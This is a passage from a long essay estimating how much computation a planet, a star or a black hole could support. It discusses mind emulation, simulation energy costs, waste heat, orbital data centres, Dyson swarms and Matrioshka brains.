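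Vision accounts for most of the first figure. One cited estimate for realistic moving images is 500 to 1,000 trillion operations per second, but it assumes that the computer draws complete pictures. The eye sees sharply only in the centre of its view, so a program that generated just the signals the retina can use would need less computation. Simulating every sound wave in a room two metres in each direction would take up to 16 trillion operations per second. People also fail to notice sizeable errors. In one experiment they accepted a 20 per cent change in an object's length when they weren't paying attention to it, and a 3 per cent change when they were.

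Simulating a body and its surroundings would take roughly 5 × 10^14 operations per second. This would add only 0.05% to the computation for an emulation that needs 10^18. But if a mind needs only 10^14, the retina-based estimate, its body and surroundings would take about five times as much computation as the mind itself, unless many minds could share that computation.

Bostrom used similar reasoning in 2003 to estimate how much computation it would take to simulate human history. He argues that most of it would go into simulating brains, since human senses take in only about 10^8 bits per second. At 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second for each brain, he estimates that the mental life of everyone who has ever lived would take 10^33 to 10^36 operations. This range looks about ten times too low. If 100 billion people have lived for an average of 50 years, their lives total 1.5 × 10^20 seconds,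 which gives 10^34 to 10^37 operations. The correction hardly affects his argument, which allows for errors of several powers of ten. At the Landauer limit for room temperature, even the top of the corrected range would take about as much energy as humanity now uses in 40 minutes. The 10^85 operations from all reachable stars would be enough for nearly 10^48 such histories at that figure.

Simulating a civilization could take far more computing power than simulating its human minds alone. Animals would add to the total if they had minds of their own. Judging by the number of synapses, a cat's brain would need about 3 per cent as much computing power as a human's, and a mouse's 0.1 per cent. Computers inside the simulated world would also add to it. Bostrom says the simulation may have to represent each of their logic elements, because people inside could check the results, but he considered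 the computing power of 2003 negligible. A single Rubin site would already perform as many operations per second as 1,400 of his emulations. A simulated society that kept building data centres would soon strain the available computing power, although whoever ran the simulation could limit what the inhabitants built.

### Simulating the planet as well

In *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe* (2025), the astrophysicist Franco Vazza reached a very different conclusion about how much energy a simulation would need. He was arguing against the idea that we already live in a simulation, but his figures also apply to a superintelligence that wants to build one. He used a theoretical upper limit on how much information an object of a given size and energy can contain, which for the Earth is about 10^75 bits. Erasing that many bits at the temperature of the cosmic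 background would take about 2.6 × 10^52 joules, the energy in the mass of more than 100,000 Suns, and the simulation would need roughly as much again at every step.

He then tried a coarser simulation that would still agree with every experiment. The IceCube observatory at the South Pole detects neutrinos, particles that pass straight through the Earth. The most energetic ones have a wavelength of about 10^-23 metres, so he required the simulation to resolve that distance throughout the planet. This cuts the information to 1.65 × 10^51 bits, and the Sun gives off enough energy to encode them in about two minutes.

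The coarser version is ruled out because it would run too slowly. To follow such a neutrino, the program would have to advance in steps of about 4 × 10^-32 seconds, and even a computer made from a black hole would take between a million and a hundred million years to simulate one second. (Vazza gives the lower end as 14 million years, but his figure in seconds works out at 1.3 million years.) With steps of 10^-20 seconds, about the shortest interval anyone has measured, he finds that simulating one second would still take between 40 and 10,000 seconds and require 10^37 watts or more.

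Vazza assumes that the program has to compute the whole planet, while Bostrom assumes that it only has to compute what the inhabitants can notice. The inside of the Earth can then be left out, distant stars need only a few visible properties, and the program can invent what an electron microscope shows when somebody looks through one. It can also monitor the inhabitants' brains to see which observations they are about to make. If someone notices a fault, the operator can edit their memory or rewind the simulation a few seconds and try again.

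In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) replies to Vazza that criticisms which assume a complete simulation "miss the point". He compares the method he has in mind to computer games that draw only what a player can see and generate new landscape as the player reaches it. Eliott Edge and Chad Ashton Brown published a commentary on Vazza's paper in 2026. An article announcing the commentary, *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, makes the same objection but calls Vazza's work technically impressive.

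Vazza's own paper weakens the case for computing the whole planet. In a footnote, he allows the simulator to send fake data to astronomers and to fake the experiences of up to a thousand astronauts. Such a simulator could presumably invent IceCube's readings too, so it wouldn't need to track neutrinos through the Earth's core. He also acknowledges that a system may need far less information than the theoretical limit. In earlier work he described the large-scale statistical evolution of the visible universe with roughly 10^17 bits, although the limit is above 10^124. He doubts that a simulation could save this much if it had to be free of errors at every scale. He is probably right, but this matters only if the inhabitants need such a simulation.

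A superintelligence creating new lives would have even less reason to simulate everything, because it would not need to deceive anyone. The inhabitants could know that they live in software, and their world could have simpler physics than ours. The superintelligence would need resources on the scale Vazza calculated only if it wanted to reproduce the physics itself, for instance in an exact rerun of the Earth's past. Simulating the whole universe would be infeasible even if the simulation included no detail finer than atoms. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (2019) estimates that this would take more than 10^80 operations per second, which would use up Bostrom's 10^85 operations in little more than a day.

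### Whether lives are the right unit

Dividing the available operations by the number needed for a human life assumes that software minds would be about as large as ours and live about as long, but they might not. Software doesn't age, so a single mind might run for a million years. Counting subjective years instead of lives avoids this problem. Bostrom's 10^58 lives come to 10^60 subjective years, however many individuals share them.

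Subjective time does not determine how large a mind should be. If the computation a mind needs is proportional to its number of synapses, the operations for one human year could run a thousand mouse-sized minds for a year each, or part of a much larger mind. A superintelligence might use all 10^47 operations per second available around a star for itself, leaving one individual where Bostrom's method would give 10^29. Signal delays might still split it up, and there is no obvious threshold at which one mind becomes several.

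Copies are harder to count. Suppose a computer runs the same emulation twice on the same inputs to guard against errors. It performs twice as many operations, but the second run only repeats the first, and philosophers could reasonably disagree about whether the computer contains one mind or two. Or suppose an emulation makes a thousand copies of itself that work for an afternoon, pass on what they learned and then stop. Counting each copy as a life seems wrong because none lives for more than a few hours, but counting them all as one ignores their different experiences. Such copies would also need little storage, because a computer could keep their shared memories once and record only the differences.

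These difficulties affect the conversion of operations into lives, but not the total of 10^85 operations, which depends only on physics and on how far the probes get. A figure such as 10^58 lives has a definite meaning only given an assumed size of mind, a lifespan and a rule for counting copies. Anyone who bases a moral argument on the number of lives has to defend all three assumptions.

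## Why would one planet not be enough?

Bostrom originally claimed only that such projects could use more than one planet's resources, which is a much weaker claim than 10^58 lives. We can test it by comparing the resources each use of computation would need with what the Earth can supply.

The Earth receives about 1.7 × 10^17 watts of sunlight and also holds fuel. In *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) find that deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen in seawater, is by far the largest fuel source they count. Fusing all of it would release 1.6 × 10^31 joules, more than twenty million times the energy in the remaining coal, oil, gas and uranium. The Sun takes about three million years to deliver that much energy to the Earth.

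### What one planet can run

The table below gives the budget for a mind that needs 10^18 operations per second, Bostrom's figure for an emulation. For present hardware, it uses the 16-bit performance of NVIDIA's Rubin site, 1.6 × 10^12 operations per joule, because an emulation may need more precision than four-bit numbers provide. The earlier figure of 21 kilowatts per mind was based on four-bit arithmetic and about a third as many operations. The last column assumes that each operation erases one bit.

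| Use | Rubin hardware, 2026 | Landauer limit at 300 K |
|---|---|---|
| One mind at human speed | 600 kW | 3 mW |
| One mind a million times faster | 600 GW | 3 kW |
| One mind at human speed for a billion years | 2 × 10^22 J | 9 × 10^13 J |
| One mind a million times faster for a billion years | 2 × 10^28 J | 9 × 10^19 J |
| Minds that the Earth's sunlight could run at human speed | 3 × 10^11 | 6 × 10^19 |

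The Earth could supply enough power for one human-sized mind, even if it ran a million times faster. On present hardware, that mind would need about 3 per cent of the power humanity uses now, if engineers could build such a machine at all. At the Landauer limit, it would need about as much power as an electric kettle.

Earth also has enough fuel to run the mind for a very long time. At the limit, the deuterium in eight cubic metres of seawater could run it at human speed for a billion years. Rubin hardware would need the deuterium in 1.7 cubic kilometres. Even running the mind a million times faster on Rubin hardware for the whole billion years would use only about a thousandth of the ocean's deuterium.

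These results depend on how much detail an emulation needs. If it had to copy the chemistry of neurons, which would take 10^25 operations per second, running it a million times faster would take only 29 gigawatts at the limit. But on Rubin hardware, speeding up the same emulation more than about 28,000 times would take more power than the Earth receives from the Sun.

With efficient hardware, a mind like ours could think faster or live longer without needing more than one planet, unless emulating it means copying every molecule. Very large numbers of minds would need more, and so would a mind vastly larger than ours. At the limit of hardware efficiency, the sunlight that reaches the Earth could run about seven billion emulations for every person now alive, or one mind that performs 6 × 10^19 times as many operations as an emulated human.

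A population of software could reach that size quickly, because copying a mind takes little time once the hardware exists. Starting from one mind, a population that doubled every year would use up the Earth's sunlight in 66 years and need a second planet a year later. On Rubin hardware, it would reach the Earth's limit after 38 doublings, so making the hardware 200 million times more efficient allows only 28 more. In practice, the time needed to build hardware would probably limit how fast the population grew.

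### Why heat runs short before matter

The Earth, with a volume of about a trillion cubic kilometres, has far more matter than these minds would need. Bostrom cites Drexler's design for a computer that would be the size of a sugar cube, not counting its cooling and power supply, and would perform 10^21 instructions per second. Suppose each cube takes up one cubic centimetre and erases one bit per instruction. Then 60 cubic kilometres of them, a block less than four kilometres wide, could use all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Memory for all 6 × 10^19 minds, at 8,000 terabytes each, would add less than one cubic kilometre at Drexler's storage density.

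Heat is a tighter limit, especially if life is to continue on the surface. The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight and radiates as much back into space. If machines add heat, the surface warms until it radiates that heat too. Warming the average surface from 288 K to 291 K takes about 5 × 10^15 watts, or about 4 per cent of the absorbed sunlight. This simple estimate ignores feedbacks such as melting ice. By the same calculation, humanity's present power use of about 2 × 10^13 watts warms the surface by roughly a hundredth of a degree, far less than greenhouse gases do.

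Running about eight billion emulations, one for each person now alive, on fusion-powered Rubin hardware would therefore warm the Earth by three degrees. Hardware at the Landauer limit could run about 2 × 10^18 emulations with the same warming.

Solar panels on the ground add less heat than fusion reactors, because the sunlight they absorb would have warmed the planet anyway. But the Earth reflects 30 per cent of the light that reaches it, and a civilization that wanted the full 1.7 × 10^17 watts would have to absorb that part too. If the greenhouse effect stayed at its present strength, the average surface temperature would rise from 15 °C to about 42 °C. Few people could then live outdoors on a planet that used the amount of power in the last row of the budget table.

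Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, used simple climate models to estimate how long an Earth-like planet could stay habitable while its inhabitants' energy use kept growing. They found that with growth of about 1 per cent a year, the planet would become uninhabitable within roughly 1,000 years, whether the energy came from its star or from the planet's own fuels.

### A computer with the mass of a planet

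Bostrom also cites Bradbury's rough estimate that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform 10^42 operations per second. That hardware would be enough for 10^24 emulations, about 16,000 times as many as the Earth's sunlight could power at the Landauer limit.

If each operation erased one bit at 300 K, the machine would need 2.9 × 10^21 watts. All the deuterium in the oceans would power it for about 170 years. An Earth-sized surface would have to reach about 3,150 K to radiate that much heat, but a hotter machine would also produce more heat per erased bit. The heat produced and the heat radiated would balance at about 6,900 K, which is hotter than the surface of the Sun and too hot for anything solid to exist. Spreading the machine out to the size of Jupiter would lower the temperature to about 1,400 K, but it would still need a power source tens of thousands of times stronger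 than the sunlight reaching the Earth.

Bostrom says in *Why Make a Matrix?* that a planet-sized computer could simulate the entire mental history of humankind by using less than a millionth of its computing power for one second. If the simulation takes 10^37 operations, the corrected upper estimate, the computer would need a hundred-thousandth of its power for that second.

Reversible computing removes most of the heat. The planetary computer could run at 300 K on the sunlight Earth receives if it erased at most about one bit in every 16,000 operations. With one error in 10^10 steps, and at Reilly and Lloyd's minimum for error correction, the whole machine would draw about 10 terawatts, half of what humanity uses now, though a real machine would use more.

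If reversible computing works that well, Bradbury's machine could run its full 10^24 minds with sunlight to spare, and a larger population would need more matter rather than more power. But 10^24 is only about 14 doublings more than the number of minds that the Earth's sunlight could run without reversible computing. A superintelligence that wanted a fixed number of minds might never need a second planet, but if it kept adding minds, reversible computing would delay that need very little.

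### What growth at 15 per cent a year would do

Nachtrieb and Smith apply the same reasoning about growth to humanity's energy use. If demand starts at D₀ and grows at a constant rate r, it reaches a limit L after

**t = ln(L/D₀) / r**

When demand grows exponentially, the time it takes to reach a limit rises only with the logarithm of that limit, so a far larger limit adds relatively little time. The Sun's total output is about two billion times the sunlight that reaches the Earth, yet at 15 per cent growth, demand would rise from the smaller amount to the larger in 143 years.

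Nachtrieb and Smith start from all the energy humanity uses now, 633 × 10^18 joules a year, and compare several growth rates. One of these, 15 per cent a year, is how fast data centres' demand for power has grown over the last five years. The last column below starts instead from the electricity data centres use, which in 2024 was 1.5 per cent of the world's total, or roughly 50 gigawatts. (Nachtrieb and Smith call this AI's share, but their data cover data centres in general.) If data centres' use has grown by 15 per cent a year since then, it is now about 65 gigawatts.

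| Limit | All energy, 1% growth | All energy, 15% growth | Data centres only, 15% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the sunlight that reaches the Earth | 910 years | 60 years | 100 years |
| Waste heat brings the surface to 100 °C | 1,000 years | 67 years | 107 years |
| Fusion has used all the ocean's deuterium | 1,930 years | 147 years | 187 years |
| The Sun's whole output | 3,060 years | 204 years | 244 years |
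| Growth requires expansion faster than light | 4,360 years | 237 years | 277 years |

The last limit applies to a civilization that expands through space and uses the full output of every star it reaches. Its power is proportional to the volume it occupies, so for its power to grow by 15 per cent a year, its radius must grow by 5 per cent a year. Once the radius is 20 light years, 5 per cent of it is one light year, and no spacecraft can travel that far in a year. At this rate, the civilization would be using every star within 20 light years only 33 years after it reached the Sun's full output, even though light takes 20 years to travel that far.

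The 67-year figure is misleading for AI, although the arithmetic is sound. It applies the growth rate of data centres to cars, heating and steelmaking, which are growing much more slowly. Total energy use has grown by about 2.1 per cent a year since 1964. If the calculation starts from the energy use of data centres alone, each limit arrives 40 years later, because data centres first have to grow about 400-fold to match all other energy use. Nachtrieb and Smith expect AI's electricity use to equal the rest of the world's only by about 2050, and their own growth rates put the date in the late 2050s.

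Boiling is also a very late threshold. If energy use grew by 15 per cent a year from today's total, heat from fusion and other fuels would warm the Earth by three degrees after about 37 years. Nachtrieb and Smith's boiling date seems to assume a starting temperature of 255 K, the temperature at which the Earth radiates to space. The surface is warmer, and using its actual temperature brings the date forward by four or five years.

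It is far less certain that the growth will continue. Fifteen per cent a year for a century is a more than million-fold increase, and Nachtrieb and Smith list several things that could slow it well before then. Electricity could become too expensive for AI services to make a profit, chips and software could become more efficient, and developers could run short of human-written text to train on. Their paper also expects computing to shift from training models to running them, which takes less power per task. Smith works for Blue Origin, a rocket company that would benefit from the move into space that the paper recommends. The table's figures are conditional. Growth at anything like the present rate would exhaust a planet within a few generations if it continued, but no one knows whether it will.

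### Moving computers into orbit

Some companies already plan to put data centres in space. Their immediate problems are finding grid connections, permits and willing neighbours on Earth. CBS News' *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites to build data centers* reports that American voters approved dozens of proposals to restrict data centres in the 2026 midterm elections. The Earth is not running out of energy, since data centres use less than a millionth of the power in the sunlight that reaches it.

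Google launched a prototype satellite for Project Suncatcher on 1 October 2026. The refrigerator-sized satellite carries four of Google's AI chips and can run them for only 15 minutes at a time before heat becomes a problem, according to WXXI News' *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space* (2026). At the end of the month, project leader Beals announced in *We've received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite* (2026) that the satellite had sent back its first AI response. Google plans to launch two more satellites in 2027 to test the laser links between them.

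Google's long-term design has clusters of 81 satellites flying within a one-kilometre radius. According to The Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space?*, Google thinks this could become feasible around 2035 if launch prices, now $1,500 to $2,900 per kilogram, fall to about $200. The prototype satellite's solar panels supply about one kilowatt, so running one emulated mind on Rubin-level hardware would take 600 such satellites.

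In January 2026, SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) quotes the company's description of the project as the "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization".

The FCC approved the constellation, called Starmind, on 25 November 2026. It dismissed objections from Amazon's satellite business, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society, whose concerns included collisions and damage to astronomy. According to TechRadar's *FCC clears SpaceX's 1-million-satellite Starmind constellation*, the approval covers only backup and control radio links, and SpaceX has to submit more documents before it can use orbits above about 600 kilometres. About 17,000 satellites are in operation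 today.

SpaceX must have one satellite in place by November 2033, a tenth of the planned million by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040, according to Marcia Smith (2026), in *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*. The company expects to start deploying them as early as 2028. A Russian news item, *Каждый спутник Star Mind от Маска получит панели мощностью свыше 250 кВт* (2026), dates the prototypes to 2027 and estimates that each rocket could carry 30 to 50 satellites. If SpaceX only just met the 2038 deadline, it would have to launch 250,000 satellites a year for the next two years. At 50 per flight, that is almost 14 flights a day. Amazon called the proposal a "lofty ambition rather than a real plan", according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026).

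A SpaceX vice-president recently put the average power of each satellite at 250 kilowatts, according to Naked Science's *SpaceX рассказала, как будут устроены ее дата-центры на орбите*. The other Russian report gives 250 kilowatts as the peak and 160 to 210 as the average. At an average of 250 kilowatts, a million satellites would supply 250 gigawatts. That is about four times what data centres on the ground use now and enough for about 400,000 emulated minds on Rubin-level hardware, but only about a 700,000th of the power in the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Adding it to humanity's present energy use would move us up Sagan's version of the Kardashev scale by about 0.0005, and Type II is more than one point away.

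Computers in orbit still have to get rid of their heat. A 250-kilowatt satellite with two-sided radiator panels at 300 K would need about 270 square metres of radiator, according to the formula in *Slysh haloes* (Garrett, 2026). SpaceX plans 230 square metres, which is plausible if its radiators run somewhat hotter. A radiator at 12 K would allow about 25 times as many bit erasures per joule, but it would have to cover more than 100 square kilometres and be far from the warmth of the Sun and the Earth.

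Computers in low orbit would still heat the planet somewhat. From the altitudes SpaceX has chosen, the Earth fills about 30 per cent of the sky, so a satellite that radiates evenly in all directions sends about 30 per cent of its heat to the Earth. This heating is negligible at 250 gigawatts. A civilization that wanted to use as much power as the Earth receives from the Sun without overheating the surface would have to put its computers much further out.

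## How much could be computed with the output of a star?

In 1960 Freeman Dyson suggested that a growing civilization might eventually surround its star with an artificial biosphere and live on nearly all of its light. Nobody would have to plan this as a single project. Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, compares it to a forest whose canopy slowly closes as each new tree takes a little more of the light. So far, by Wright's estimate, the solar panels in Earth orbit cover roughly 0.1 square kilometres and block less than a billionth of a billionth of the Sun's light.

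A solid shell around the Sun, as the name "Dyson sphere" suggests, would collapse because the Sun's gravity would pull every part of it inward. Thicker walls wouldn't help because they would weigh more. For steel at the Earth's distance from the Sun, the pressure within the wall would be about 3.5 × 10^12 pascals, more than a thousand times what high-strength steel can bear. Spinning the shell would relieve the load at its equator but not at its poles.

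A shell would also drift, because the star's gravitational pulls on the parts of a uniform spherical shell cancel out wherever the star sits inside it. After a small push, nothing would stop the shell from sliding until it hit the star. A Dyson swarm avoids both problems because each satellite follows its own orbit.

A swarm soon has to give off as much power in heat as it absorbs in light, whatever it does with the energy. Garrett notes that chemical storage holds at most about one electronvolt (1.6 × 10^-19 joules) per atom. At that density, a swarm with the mass of the Earth would be full after storing the Sun's output for about 16 hours.

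### The limit for one star

A swarm can compute because starlight arrives with little entropy and leaves as heat with much more. A joule of radiation carries about 19 times as much entropy at 300 K as at 5,772 K, the temperature of the Sun's surface. The computers can add the difference, and each erased bit adds at least k ln 2. Dividing one by the other gives Wright's limit:

**r = (4/3) × (L / kT ln 2) × (1 − T/Tₛ)**

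Here r is the number of bits erased per second, L is the star's output in watts and k is Boltzmann's constant. T is the temperature of the swarm's radiators and Tₛ that of the star's surface, both in kelvins. The middle term applies the Landauer limit to the star's whole output. The last term is the Carnot efficiency, the largest share of heat that an engine running between those two temperatures can turn into work. The factor of 4/3 is consistent with the Landauer limit because radiation exerts pressure, which makes it carry a third more entropy per joule than heat passing between two solid bodies at the same temperature.

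For the Sun with radiators at 300 K, the limit is about 1.7 × 10^47 erasures per second, close to the 10^47 operations per star that Bostrom assumed. With radiators at 10 K, it is about 5 × 10^48. The table gives the size of a complete shell that radiates only outward, which Wright uses as a simple model of a swarm. An au is the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

| Radiator temperature | Radius | Area compared with 300 K | Bits erased per second |
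|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 0.15 au | 0.008 | 4.4 × 10^46 |
| 300 K | 1.7 au | 1 | 1.7 × 10^47 |
| 100 K | 15 au | 81 | 5.2 × 10^47 |
| 30 K | 170 au | 10,000 | 1.8 × 10^48 |
| 10 K | 1,500 au | 810,000 | 5.3 × 10^48 |

According to Garrett, starlight and the cosmic background prevent anything in the Galaxy's disc from cooling below 3.5 to 4 K. With radiators at 4 K, the Sun's light could power about 1.3 × 10^49 bit erasures per second, only 80 times as many as at 300 K.

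The Sun's light could power about 6 × 10^20 of Bostrom's emulations on NVIDIA's Rubin hardware using 16-bit arithmetic, or about 10^29 at the Landauer limit for 300 K. Reversible computers could take far more steps than the Landauer limit suggests, because the limit applies only to erased bits. A swarm of them at 300 K, with enough hardware, could take about 5 × 10^55 steps per second if one step in 10^10 had an error and error correction were ideal.

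The limit also assumes near-perfect engines. An ordinary panel radiates some heat back towards the star, so Wright relies on optical circulators, devices that send incoming and outgoing light along different paths. Other researchers have described chains of circulators and heat engines that could approach the Carnot efficiency. Wright treats these schemes as proof that physics allows the limit, and doesn't claim that they are practical. He also considers engines that lose efficiency because heat takes time to flow through them, and with those the 300 K swarm would still perform about 1.4 × 10^47 erasures per second.

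### Bradbury's Matrioshka brain

Robert Bradbury designed a computer that would use a star's energy more than once. He began developing it in 1997, and in July 1999 he named it the "Matrioshka brain", after the Russian dolls that fit inside one another. Several layers of computers would orbit the star. The innermost would run on starlight and radiate its waste heat outward, the next would run on that heat, and so on. Bradbury thought a single layer might use about 30 per cent of the star's energy, while nested layers could use 80 to 90 per cent. The whole machine would have at least 10^15 times the thinking capacity of humanity.

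The design was only ever a sketch. Bradbury (1999) warned in *Matrioshka Brains* that the manuscript had not been peer reviewed, and told readers to believe it only if they could convince themselves it was accurate.

Bradbury's mailing-list post *Reversible computing & MBrains* (1999) answers an objection from the programmer Wei Dai, who argued that each computer would pollute the others with waste heat. Bradbury replied that heat would flow only outward, though the colder outer layers would need more and more radiator material. He would build each layer from whatever worked best at its temperature, with candidates ranging from titanium carbide to high-temperature superconductors. Dai proposed computing and erasing in separate places. A computer that never erased anything could send its unwanted bits to the edge of the civilization, or to a black hole, to be erased there.

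Wright found a more basic problem with nesting, which is that an inner layer does some of the computation closer to the star but doesn't increase the total. Suppose a layer with radiators at 1,000 K surrounds the Sun, inside another with radiators at 300 K. By his formula, the inner layer can erase 4.4 × 10^46 bits per second. The outer layer receives the same power, but from a source at 1,000 K instead of 5,772 K, so its Carnot efficiency is only 70 per cent and it can erase 12.4 × 10^46. Together they erase 1.7 × 10^47 bits per second, exactly as many as the outer layer could erase without the inner one.

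If the engines fall short of the Carnot efficiency, nesting can reduce the total amount of computation. If heat flow limited the engines, adding the inner layer would reduce the total by about 19 per cent. Every extra layer also has to be steered and maintained.

Nesting does help when an operation takes the same energy at every temperature, which is a reasonable description of hardware that uses far more energy than the Landauer limit. A joule can then do work in one layer, turn into heat and do work again in the next. Wright calculates that five layers, with temperatures from 1,000 K down to 10 K, could together put 3.6 times the star's output to work. Infinitely many layers over the same range would raise this only to 5.4 times. So Bradbury's design suits inefficient computers, although he presented it as the best possible architecture for a superintelligence.

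### Why scarce material favours hot swarms

A colder radiator has to be larger, because the heat it radiates per unit area is proportional to the fourth power of its temperature. A shell at half the temperature needs 16 times the area to shed the same power, but it allows only about twice as many erasures. If mass is proportional to area, the computing output of a complete shell therefore grows only as the fourth root of its mass, and doubling the material adds only about 19 per cent.

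A civilization with too little material to catch most of a star's light can compute the most by building close to the star. A panel ten times further out gets a hundredth of the light, but its temperature falls only to about a third, so it erases about a thirtieth as many bits. Wright finds that the best distance for a small swarm can be as little as 1.6 stellar radii from the star's centre. A panel that close to the Sun would reach about 4,600 K, which is hotter than any known solid can survive, so in practice the melting point of the hardware would set the minimum distance.

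As the swarm grows, panels start to shade one another. Wright considers a swarm whose panels avoid collisions but not shadows, and which catches this share of the light:

**share of light caught = 1 − e^(−τ)**

The optical depth, τ, of a swarm is the total area of its panels divided by the area of a sphere at the same distance from the star. A swarm with enough panels to cover that sphere once catches 63 per cent of the light, and one with twice as many catches 86 per cent. Wright finds that a computing swarm does best with an optical depth of about 2. Its panels are then about 70 per cent as far from the star as a solid shell of the same area would be. Once a swarm has reached this optical depth at the closest safe distance, its builders should use further material to extend it outward, where it can run colder.

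A civilization able to reach another star would usually do better to build a second swarm there than to add the extra material to the first. Identical swarms around two Sun-like stars produce twice the output of one swarm with twice the mass, whereas doubling the output at a single star would take 16 times the mass.

### The case for computing in the cold

Garrett argues that mature civilizations may prefer to compute far from their stars, at temperatures of about 28 K to 5 K. Around the Sun, this zone extends from roughly 100 to 3,000 au, well beyond Neptune. Computers would stay colder there, so each joule could erase more bits. Some superconductors, which carry current without resistance, would work without refrigeration beyond about 9 au. Niobium, which must be much colder to superconduct, would work without refrigeration beyond about 900 au.

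Running at 12 K requires an enormous radiator. Each watt of waste heat needs 425 square metres, about the area of a basketball court. Collecting the weak sunlight at that distance takes no extra area, because the same sheet can collect light and radiate heat, and the area needed for each grows at the same rate with distance.

Garrett estimates the mass by assuming a film that weighs 5 grams per square metre, which is within the range of current solar sails. Processors and supporting structures would add to the mass.

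| Power shed at 12 K | Mass of film | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's present use | 4 × 10^13 kg | 0.2 of Halley's Comet |
| One ten-thousandth of the Sun's output | 8 × 10^22 kg | 1.3 times the Kuiper belt |
| All the output of a faint red dwarf | 1.2 × 10^24 kg | 0.2 of the Earth |
| All the Sun's output | 8 × 10^26 kg | 0.4 of Jupiter |

The Kuiper belt is the ring of icy bodies beyond Neptune. Garrett regards such debris as the easiest material to obtain in a planetary system, since rockets can escape these small bodies at speeds of metres per second. But debris wouldn't be enough for the last row, which comes to more than 130 Earth masses. The four rocky planets total about two Earth masses, and Jupiter is mostly hydrogen and helium.

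Enough thin film to use the Sun's whole output at 300 K would have a mass of about 2 × 10^21 kilograms, a little more than twice that of Ceres, the largest asteroid. This estimate depends on the film being thin. *Matrioshka Brain* (Eddison, Marsden and colleagues, 2017), an undergraduate physics exercise, assumed 11 iron shells, each a metre thick. Those shells would have a total mass of 1.2 × 10^28 kilograms, more than four times that of all the planets combined.

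A hot swarm is better if a civilization runs short of material before energy, and a cold one is better if energy runs short first. At 300 K, a square metre of film sheds 390,000 times as much heat as at 12 K and can support about 16,000 times as many erasures per second. But each joule allows 25 times as many erasures at 12 K as at 300 K.

Garrett accepts Wright's scaling but thinks energy may be the tighter constraint, especially for a long-lived civilization, though he says nobody can know in advance. But the starlit swarms he considers easy to build capture only about a ten-thousandth of a Sun-like star's light, or less. A civilization that captures so little isn't short of light, and could compute far more by moving the same film inward. Material in the cold zone would have to be about 16,000 times easier to make to make up the difference. A longer lifetime wouldn't change this, because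 the light that escapes is lost.

The argument for cold computing is much stronger for machines that run on stored fuel, because any energy they save remains available. It also applies to a swarm that already catches nearly all of its star's light and has no other star within reach. Signals would take about nine days to travel from the star to a shell at 10 K, so such a shell suits many separate minds better than a single mind that has to act as a whole.

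### Keeping a swarm in order

A dense swarm of satellites can destroy itself if nobody controls it. *Ground to Dust* (Lacki, 2025) describes how satellites that drift onto crossing orbits collide at high speed, and how each collision can throw out hundreds of fragments. Even a fragment much smaller than a satellite moves fast enough to destroy one. The fragments cause more collisions until the whole swarm is dust. The same process threatens satellites around the Earth, which are far less densely packed.

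We can estimate roughly how long a panel would last before something hit it. Suppose round panels on random orbits fill a region about as deep as its distance from the star. Then

**time between hits ≈ orbital period / 25τ**

By this estimate, a panel at the Earth's distance, in a swarm with an optical depth of 1, would go about two weeks between hits. *Dust to Dust* (2026) similarly concludes that such a swarm, left alone on random orbits, "would immediately self-destruct". Curtis and colleagues' workshop report cites Lacki's result as showing that uncontrolled swarms can fail within a few orbits. By the same estimate, a panel in one of Garrett's examples, a cold swarm at 550 au with an optical depth of 2 × 10^-7, would go more than two billion years between hits.

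So the dense swarms in Wright's calculation need constant steering. Curtis and colleagues say that small satellites could steer without fuel, using the pressure of light on their panels and of heat leaving their radiators. The steering would have to continue even when the computers were idle, so a civilization that wanted to sleep until the universe was colder would have to leave the steering system on or take the swarm apart first.

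Light pressure also limits how thin the panels can be. On Garrett's film, it cancels about 15 per cent of the Sun's gravity, so the film can still follow a stable orbit. If a body on a circular orbit released film lighter than about 1.5 grams per square metre, sunlight would push the film out of the solar system. Below about 0.8 grams per square metre, light pressure exceeds gravity and no closed orbit is possible at any distance.

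### Black holes as power stations

Gas falling towards a black hole forms a disc, heats up through friction and shines before it crosses the edge of the hole. Curtis and colleagues give outputs of 10^37 to 10^40 watts, or 26 billion to 26 trillion times the Sun's, for brightly shining holes of a million to a billion solar masses. At 300 K, the lower output would allow about 5 × 10^57 erasures per second by Wright's formula.

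The workshop participants considered a black hole of a million solar masses shining at its Eddington limit, the brightness at which light pressure balances gravity's pull on the infalling gas. Computers would have to orbit about 3.3 light years away to stay near 300 K. The black hole at the centre of the Milky Way is ten million to a hundred million times fainter than its own limit. If the million-solar-mass black hole were equally far below its limit, computers could orbit at about 100 au, but it would supply only 300 to 3,000 times the Sun's power.

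Finding enough material for a swarm around the brighter hole would be a serious problem. At 5 grams per square metre, enough film to radiate 10^37 watts at 300 K would have nearly 30 times the Sun's mass. Only 1 or 2 per cent of a typical star consists of elements heavier than helium, so making the film could require material from more than a thousand stars. Running the swarm at 1,000 K would cut its mass to about a fifth of the Sun's, but would also reduce the number of erasures by roughly two-thirds.

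Bright discs also produce intense ultraviolet light, X-rays and winds that wear away panels. Curtis and colleagues think unprotected panels could disappear completely in less than a million years, though they call the timescale uncertain. The swarm would need self-repairing shields. Nearby stars could disturb its orbits, and exploding ones could damage it, so its builders might have to clear them away first. A fainter black hole would be safer and need a smaller swarm.

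Builders could raise a black hole's output by steering stars into it, which the participants called "stoking the fire". A fast-spinning hole could turn at most 32 per cent of the infalling mass into usable energy. At that efficiency, producing 10^37 watts would take one Sun's mass every 180 years, and 10^40 watts would take more than five Suns a year. A civilization that wanted to run for as long as possible would have to feed the hole much more slowly.

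## How would the resources be gathered, and has anyone been seen doing it?

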